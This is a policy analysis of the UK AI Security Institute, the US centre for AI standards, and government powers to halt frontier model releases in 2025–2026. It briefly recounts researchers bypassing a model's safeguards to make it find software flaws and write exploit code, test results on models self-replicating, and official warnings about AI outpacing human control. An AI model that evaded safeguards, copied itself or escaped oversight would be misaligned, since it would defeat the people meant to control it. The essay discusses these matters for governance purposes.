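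The rest of the institute's work continued. Kyle promised that it "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. He had a point, since the UK government had put both safety and security within the institute's scope in 2023. But one of its four original areas was the effect of AI on society, where bias would naturally belong. Kyle's letter also left room for work on loss of control. He cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

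The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the work with the defence laboratory. The group took it as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence, which it considered itself a security risk because hackers can exploit weaknesses in the models. An institute that helped the armed forces adopt a model might also find it awkward to criticise that model later.

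Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) took the opposite view and welcomed the British name. It argued that the phrase "AI safety" made people think of machines escaping human control, a "science fantasy" that distracted policymakers from real dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks.

### America's change in June 2025

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, gave a more combative reason when he renamed the American institute on 3 June. He complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The complaint was odd because the institute had never had the power to regulate anyone.

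Lutnick kept most of what the institute did. The US centre stayed inside NIST and would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. He also told it to assess foreign AI systems, including whether a hostile state had hidden a way into them, and to track how American AI compared with its rivals. He made the centre the industry's main contact in the government.

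The new task list left out one of the original tasks, developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content. It also did not mention loss of control, though the words "such as" allowed the centre to study it.

Carvao (2025) thought the government had moved from reducing long-term risks and answering to the public towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all" (*Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*). MacKenzie presented the change as a new name for the same core mission (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). MacKenzie's view held up fairly well for the first year, because the centre kept testing models and signed up more developers.

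### What a security mission could give an adviser, and what it could cost

An institute without powers needs others to act on its findings, and security agencies make useful allies. Ministers listen to them, and the organisations that run hospitals and power stations are used to taking their advice. The agencies also hold secrets that testers need. For example, judging whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work requires knowing how such a weapon is made. On this reading, a security mission gives an advisory institute standing that at least partly makes up for its lack of powers.

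On the other reading, having these allies also has disadvantages for the adviser. If a biased model unfairly refuses someone a loan, no security agency will take an interest. Security work is also secret, so the institute may lose some of its freedom to publish, which is one of the few ways it can put pressure on a developer. And presidents and prime ministers like to control national security closely, so the institute may come to depend on the favour of a few senior officials, who might even decide to do its job themselves.

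The British record gives only limited support to the worry about narrower research. Ten months after the change of name, the AI Security Institute reported that models' success rate on its tests of self-replication had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. In these tests, a model tries to carry out steps needed to copy itself across the internet. The institute thought models would probably still fail in real conditions. It also studied political persuasion, and in June 2026 it published a test, in five languages, of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. None of this is ordinary crime or defence work. But the institute did drop bias from its agenda, as Kyle had announced.

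### How the White House sidelined the US centre

In April 2026 the White House made Collin Burns resign as director of the US centre after four days, a decision that Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, lasted three months.

In May the centre's notice of its new testing agreements disappeared from its website. White House officials had told the centre to remove it while they finished the June executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

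After President Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. Others were annoyed because the order seemed to give a new group work that the centre was already doing. A White House memo on national security, released around the same time, named the security officials who would deal with AI threats and left the centre out.

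OpenAI sided with the centre and asked the government to give the centre more money and responsibility. Companies don't usually support an agency that inspects them, but OpenAI may well have preferred testers it knew to security officials who might delay a launch.

By then the centre's security mission was a year old, but it did not protect the centre. After Mythos, AI became an urgent security problem, and the people who normally handle such problems in Washington wanted to run the response. According to Politico's list, as reproduced by Transformer, the officials who first discussed Mythos at the White House included the Treasury Secretary and the White House staff secretary but nobody from the centre. Fall joined technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday.

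The centre had still not resumed its reports by 8 November 2026, according to the Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Members of Congress had been asking since August why it had stopped. The closest thing to a new publication was DualChem, a set of tests that the AI company Scale produced through a partnership with the centre and released on 28 October. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains that the tests should help government agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry. But a company published them, and they do not replace the centre's own account of how safely a particular model behaves.

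Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

In October the president also created a possible rival to the centre, a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the force's subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards, all of which were already on the centre's task list.

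The centre has kept some of its influence. It continued to test models and advise other agencies after the reports stopped, and in July Transformer noted that the centre was expected to play a "crucial" part in the administration's voluntary standards. It may have persuaded officials or developers of things outsiders don't know about. But without its reports, Congress and the public can't tell whether anyone acted on what it found.

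### The UK institute's allies

In London, the security agencies worked with the institute and did not try to replace it. Adam Beaumont, its interim director from September 2025, had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, used the institute's findings on models from Anthropic and OpenAI to advise British organisations on their defences. This is good evidence for the hopeful reading, because the findings had a practical effect without any developer's agreement.

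The institute has been less attentive to Parliament. In July 2026 a Commons committee asked to meet its staff as part of an inquiry into AI and the workforce. According to a letter that the UK Parliament published in September, the institute did not reply for almost two months and then offered a date when MPs would be away for their party conferences. This may just have been poor organisation. But an institute that depends on ministers has more reason to respond to ministers than to the MPs who hold them to account.

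The institute's good connections did not always get results either. That September, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reported Andy Burnham's reply in the Commons to a question about Anthropic withholding its latest model from the institute. He agreed that AI posed risks to national security, added that it might also help solve them, and pointed out that he had given his AI minister a seat at the Cabinet table.

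### The letter of 29 November 2026

Burnham sounded much more worried two months later. On 29 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned him in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI systems might soon develop their own successors without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The government published the letter the next day.

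The directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They believe, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

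The institute had been measuring how quickly AI models' hacking ability was growing. By February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling in under five months, down from eight, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

At least in Britain, adopting "security" in its name did not stop the institute from using its access to the Prime Minister to warn him about loss of control, a subject that Brookings had dismissed as fantasy in 2025.

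Burnham read the directors' main conclusion to a committee of MPs on 30 November. He called for an international agreement based on four principles, which 10 Downing Street set out the next day:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
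- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

He had already pressed Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on what they were seeing in their research, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. At home, alongside the new Cabinet committee, he ordered a review of every department's cyber defences and promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make essential services such as hospitals and water companies report serious attacks within 24 hours. He also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

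Most of these domestic measures protect the organisations that attackers might target. None would force a developer to submit a model for testing or to slow its research, although the letter was about what developers were doing. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain "shouldn't need their permission" to look inside the laboratories and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

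It is hard to know how much of Burnham's response was due to the letter. A cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline in the week before he received it, and he believed the attackers had used AI. According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Tom Ough of UnHerd thought it took both the attack and the letter to get the Prime Minister "truly exercised". The attack probably made the subject urgent, while the institute gave him a specific danger to talk about that the attack alone would not have suggested.

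On the day Burnham spoke, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, the Associated Press reported. Burnham had spoken to him two days earlier, but nothing published so far links the delay to that call or the letter.

Both institutes took on security work and neither had powers, so something else must explain why their fortunes differed. The simplest explanation is that successive British governments wanted what their institute offered. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded it, and two Labour prime ministers have continued to work closely with it. No British government has yet wanted it to keep quiet, but it is part of the science department, so a minister could presumably stop its reports with an instruction, much as officials did in Washington.

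### What a law without powers would protect

The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the US centre a statutory footing but no regulatory powers. The House science committee considered the bill in the last week of June 2026. The bill would write the centre's existing work into law and order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority or money. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to another department, because the Commerce Department exists mainly to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. The Department of Energy, for instance, has supercomputers and experience of national security work.

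Brookings had made a similar proposal in March 2025, calling for Congress to make the institute permanent and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan experts, but keep testing voluntary. According to Transformer, the new bill is likely to help protect the centre from political influence, and the added stability might attract better staff.

The protection would depend on what Congress wrote into the law. A law that did no more than fix the centre's existence and tasks would have made little difference to most of what happened in 2025 and 2026:

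| Event | Would such a law have prevented it? | What else the law would need |
|---|---|---|
| New priorities, June 2025 | Partly: Lutnick could have added tasks but not dropped a required one | A list of risks that the centre must study |
| Director removed after four days, April 2026 | No | Limits on dismissal, which courts might not uphold |
| Notice of agreements taken down, May 2026 | No | A duty to publish agreements |
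| Public reports halted, June 2026 | No | A duty to publish results by a deadline, with an exception for dangerous details |
| Informal reporting to the White House, autumn 2026 | Probably not | A fixed chain of command and regular reports to Congress |

The basic law would mainly prevent a president from abolishing the centre, which nobody has tried to do. A duty to publish would be more useful, though officials who disliked a finding could still release a thin summary or declare the details secret, so Congress would have to check on them. It may soon be keener to do so, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026 and have promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If the outgoing Congress does not pass the bill before early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

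### Are regulators safer from political pressure?

A regulator's decisions have legal force, so a government that wants a different decision can't simply ignore them. In the autumn of 2020 the FDA, the American medicines regulator, drafted guidance asking makers of COVID-19 vaccines to follow most volunteers for two months after their last dose before applying for emergency approval. This would have made approval before the November presidential election almost impossible, and the White House held the guidance back. On 6 October the FDA published the criteria anyway, in papers for a meeting of its outside advisers. The White House cleared the guidance the same day, although President Trump called it a "political hit job".

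The FDA could resist pressure because no company could sell a vaccine without its approval. The US centre had no such power over anyone when Cairncross told it to stop publishing. But the FDA did not always resist. In March 2020 it authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for emergency use against COVID-19 after Trump promoted it, and it withdrew the authorisation in June because the drug was unlikely to work.

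A government can also change who runs a regulator without changing its powers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can block mergers and fine some of the world's largest companies. In January 2025, ministers who wanted it to do more for economic growth replaced its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. Less than a month later, Kyle renamed the UK institute, and neither change required a new law.

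Laws that protect regulators from dismissal don't always work. In June 2025 Trump removed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, although the law allows a president to dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson said he was given no such reason. An American AI regulator could block a release that the US centre can only warn about, but a president who disliked its decisions would have more reason to replace its leaders than the centre's.

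## Can a government stop a release when its institute cannot?

People who want institutes to stay advisory respond to the worry about ignored warnings by arguing that an institute that can't block a model can still warn a minister who can. The US government had the power to do so in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release. British ministers had no such power. The European Commission gained it on 2 August 2026 but does not appear to have used it yet.

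### An American order that created no new powers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. He gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models the framework covers. Developers can then offer the government early access for up to 30 days, and officials help choose which partners get the model next.

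The US centre got a small part in this. Trump gave the design work to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, and told them to consult several others, including the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST. The NSA director does not have to consult NIST or the centre when deciding whether a model is covered.

Trump's order does not authorise mandatory licensing, but it leaves every department's existing legal powers intact. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used some of those powers against Anthropic.

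### How the government withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying system, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of organisations defending computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total helping it attack Fable's safeguards before the launch.

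Then researchers at Amazon got round the safeguards and had Fable identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive told officials. At 5.21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to shut out every foreign national, including its own foreign staff and foreigners living in the United States. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

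The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the flaw could make a cyber weapon work. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports Sacks's account that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases.

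Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its claims are specific enough for a rival or an institute to check, and the government did not publish its evidence.

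The Commerce Department sent the letter, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president. They included Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seems to have had less influence.

The US centre had apparently tested the models a few days earlier, with little effect on the decision. Anthropic says the centre's researchers have since tested both the original and improved safeguards, and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government withdrew a model whose safeguards its own testers rate highly. The testers might still have supported the order, because strong safeguards can have one dangerous gap. But the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, so outsiders can't read its conclusions.

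### Was using a chatbot an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but none had been as broad as this one.

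Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, revealing which rules the department had relied on. One covers military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. Another, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the first rule an odd choice, because the department applied it to foreigners from every country and did not explain which military uses worried it.

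A more basic problem is that a customer who asks Fable a question receives an answer but not the model. The department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the rules didn't already cover it.

The government could reply that access to Fable gives away some of its technology, because a competitor can train its own model on millions of Fable's answers. The Harvard essay argues that this reply would probably fail, because export rules on sharing software with foreigners inside the United States already exclude the version that runs on a computer, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the original code. But Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, called the legal authority plausible. The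 company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the judge may never have to decide.

### The limits on GPT-5.6 and the return of access

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 would go only to a small group of partners at first, as the White House had asked. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that officials would approve access customer by customer. OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials when Lutnick phoned Sam Altman, its chief executive, and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies, so even a company that was trying to cooperate couldn't be sure whose permission it needed.

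The government had cited no law, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Altman accepted extensive safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. OpenAI said the arrangement should not become permanent, because it kept useful tools from businesses and from people who defend computer networks. Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing the model, and that both companies thought officials had overreacted.

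On the day GPT-5.6 launched, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a "fragile truce". Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted more harmless coding work. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help officials test them, and prompt warnings about serious flaws.

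An institute could normally only request these things. The order may therefore have improved the government's access to models, though Anthropic had already been working with the US government for nearly two years.

### Licensing without published criteria

In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball argued in late June that Trump's voluntary scheme had become compulsory licensing. He was joining OpenAI, one of the two companies affected, but wrote that these were not OpenAI's views. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. He expected officials to keep refusing general releases until they had a safety standard, and worried they might keep the standard secret or write a poor one.

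Ball thinks the dangers are real and that the government was right to want something done. But he points out that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in its first few months on sale, so each week of delay is expensive. He also thinks engineers need large numbers of ordinary users to find out where safeguards are too weak or too strict. And if only a few powerful organisations can use the best models, they will become even more powerful.

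Ball's forecast of refusals was wrong in Fable's case, because the government let it return within days. His complaint about missing criteria holds up better. Lutnick's letter on Mythos said only that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", and officials published no test that another developer could use to prepare. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes Shakeel Hashim of Transformer making a similar point about the original order, which he said was "not based on any formal testing process".

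A month later, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) called the arrangement a "secretive, ad hoc licensing system" in a Brookings commentary, *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. They want Congress to require a licence for frontier models, based on independent audits against published standards, with approval automatic if officials don't respond in time. They warn that this won't matter if the president can still use export controls as a "kill switch". Congress would have to make export orders follow the new law's standards too. A new regulator would face the same problem, because officials who disliked its decision to allow a release could overrule it with a letter.

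By July some officials also wanted a more predictable system. Bessent had helped draft a plan for an independent AI regulator, similar to FINRA, under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the White House was reviewing it, according to Eastland and Cook. The administration had just used emergency powers and was still considering a regulator, which weakens the idea that those powers make one unnecessary.

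The White House finished the voluntary framework first. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials met the deadline at the start of August and had begun discussing what to do next. The White House did not publish the framework, and the AI Now Institute complained about this that month. Officials have good reason to keep the tests secret, because developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. It is harder to see why they would need to hide who makes the decision, how long it takes, or how a company can challenge it.

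### What British ministers could do about a weapon-making model

In January 2026, an MP asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model that the UK institute thought might seriously help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Kanishka Narayan's written answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, named no power to do either. He said Britain regulates AI where people use it. The Procurement Act 2023 can keep a risky supplier out of the public sector, and other laws protect against chemical and biological incidents.

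None of this would stop the release. The Procurement Act might prevent a government department from buying the model, but a terrorist could still subscribe to it. British law also makes it a crime to produce chemical or biological weapons, but the model may already have helped someone do so before the police can arrest them. Narayan was more candid in July, when he conceded to a Commons committee that Britain could not stop a dangerous release.

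Narayan did not mention Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations if a serious emergency has happened or is about to happen and existing laws are inadequate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic. They would probably struggle to show that a model was about to cause an emergency if its developer disagreed. An order against an American company might also have little effect outside Britain.

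### The clause in the cyber security bill

On 12 October Narayan announced changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services such as energy and water. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that he said the changes would help the authorities learn of serious AI incidents and near misses, review them properly, and reduce the risks of AI in essential services. The clause the government tabled that month sounds considerably stronger. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and impose sanctions if they refuse.

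The clause would apply to these companies through their customers. If an energy company or data centre used a model, or built on one with public weights, the developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the law. This is a clever way for a country without its own frontier developers to gain some power over foreign ones. But it might not cover a dangerous model that no British essential service used, and it would not have covered Mythos 5.1 in September for that reason.

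As Smith describes it, the clause would provide three of the five powers that people often confuse: access, information and penalties. She does not describe a power to hold back a general release. After Narayan's speech, Richard Wainwright, an executive at the security company Okta, called on ministers to consider adding kill switches to the bill, so he evidently thought the plans lacked them.

In Smith's account, the government would hold these powers and politicians would decide on sanctions. The UK institute would be an obvious choice to run the tests, but someone else would have the power to act on its findings. This arrangement would be closer to the Commons committee's plan for a separate regulator than to an institute with its own powers.

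Smith criticises the clause, particularly how the government introduced it. Ministers added it at the last stage when Parliament could make substantial changes, so she expected only one real day of debate, on 26 October. Her complaint is fair because the powers are so broad, especially if ministers have wide discretion over when to use them. At the start of December, 10 Downing Street was still promising to pass the bill, so the powers were not yet law.

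### The European Commission's power to restrict and fine

Unlike the British government, the European Commission can act against a model under a law specifically about AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has let it ask the developer of a model on the EU market to meet its legal duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. Under Article 101, the fine can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer that gives misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation.

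The Act gives developers several protections that Anthropic did not have in June. The Commission can begin with a formal dialogue, in which the developer may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers by early December 2026, but four months is too short to conclude much. Under the Digital Services Act, a similar EU law for online platforms, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. A developer might also fix a problem quietly during the dialogue, and the public might never learn how serious it was.

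A fine that takes two years to impose would be little help against a model that could be dangerous in its first week. The Commission could order restrictions on the model sooner, because it doesn't have to impose a fine first. Officials would still need enough evidence to defend the order in court, and they may be reluctant to use a new law's strongest power when the test result is uncertain.

### Emergency powers as a substitute for a regulator

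The American case supports the defenders of advisory institutes on speed. The Commerce Department sent a single letter, and Anthropic disabled both models within hours. A regulator that had to follow a procedure would probably have been slower.

But the department used a law about foreigners to deal with a hacking tool, which is just as dangerous in the hands of an American criminal. The order kept the models from American criminals only because Anthropic couldn't tell who its users were. A developer that checked passports when customers signed up could obey a similar order and still serve citizens and permanent residents in the United States. As Rozenshtein points out, such controls can also shut out foreign researchers at the company who are needed to fix the flaw.

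An export ban is also drastic. In June, American officials imposed one within three days over a flaw that may have been minor, although Ayres and Braithwaite would expect officials whose only sanction is severe to hesitate. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that businesses that had built Fable into their software could lose service too, even if all their staff were American. A regulator could have ordered Anthropic to fix the filter within a week and restricted the model only if the company failed to do so.

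Suspicions about the government's motives also made the order harder to trust. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was fighting that decision in court. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the export controls, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Officials may still have been responding to a real danger, but without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor the government could show whether the company had been treated differently from its rivals.

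Emergency powers may also fail if a developer challenges them in court. Anthropic obeyed an order of doubtful legality, and OpenAI agreed to a request that it disliked. Another developer might have sued and won, and the government would then have had to find another law or let the release go ahead. Emergency powers are therefore better as a backup to a regulator, for dangers that its law does not cover, than as a replacement for one.

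### Power without advice, and advice without power

In the invented case of the hospital network, the US government could probably stop the launch by Friday if someone persuaded the right officials. But those officials wouldn't have to ask the US centre whether the test result justified an order, or listen if the centre told them it did not.

In Britain the institute could explain the result to the Prime Minister within a day, and he could phone the company. The EU AI Office would have one advantage, because the people who understood the test would work for the body with the power to act. EU law also gives outside scientists a formal way to alert the office to a dangerous model. But the office would probably have to wait to act until the developer put the agent on the European market.

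In Leveson's terms, Britain can observe the process but cannot act on it. The United States could do both in June, but it made little use of its best observers when it acted. Acting this way may be worse than having no power at all if officials are responding to a false alarm.

The United States could avoid this problem without creating a regulator. Officials were free to ask the centre for an assessment before they sent the letter, and a future president could tell them to ask. Congress could also require an assessment, and require the government to publish a summary of it within a few days of any emergency order. The defenders' argument depends on some arrangement like this, because the state's power can make up for the institute's weakness only if the people who hold that power listen to the institute.

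### Foreign developers and public weights

The United States can order its own developers to withdraw a model worldwide. Britain and the EU can mostly control only what companies sell to their own citizens, and a company that dislikes their rules can choose not to release its model there. According to Smith, the study of 375 model releases mentioned earlier found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith attributes this to regulation, but Britain has no law like the AI Act, so rules made specifically for frontier models can't explain the 7% there.

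In June, customers in allied countries also lost Fable without warning, over a dispute in which their governments had no say. A University of Surrey white paper, which has not yet been peer reviewed, calls this problem a "foreign kill switch" and recommends that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments and run frontier models on computers inside the country. It also compares AI with satellite navigation. Europe built its own system, Galileo, partly because the United States could switch off GPS, and American restrictions on AI could encourage similar duplication.

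None of these powers would help much once a model's weights are public. American export rules exempt software already in wide circulation, so the June method would be weakest against a model anyone can download. A government has to stop this kind of release before it happens, which usually means its testers must see the model early.

Even that would only work for developers the government can reach. Moonshot generally publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and if Anthropic's tests were right, one of them could already do what alarmed officials about Fable. Neither Washington nor Brussels could have stopped Moonshot from publishing it in China. They could stop local companies from offering the model as a service, but criminals could still run it on their own hardware.

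Governments mainly have to rely on better defences against such models. The Surrey researchers found that the AI-assisted attacks documented so far exploited ordinary weaknesses, such as outdated software and unchanged factory passwords. They argue that a country with limited money gets more protection from fixing these weaknesses in essential services than from training its own advanced model.
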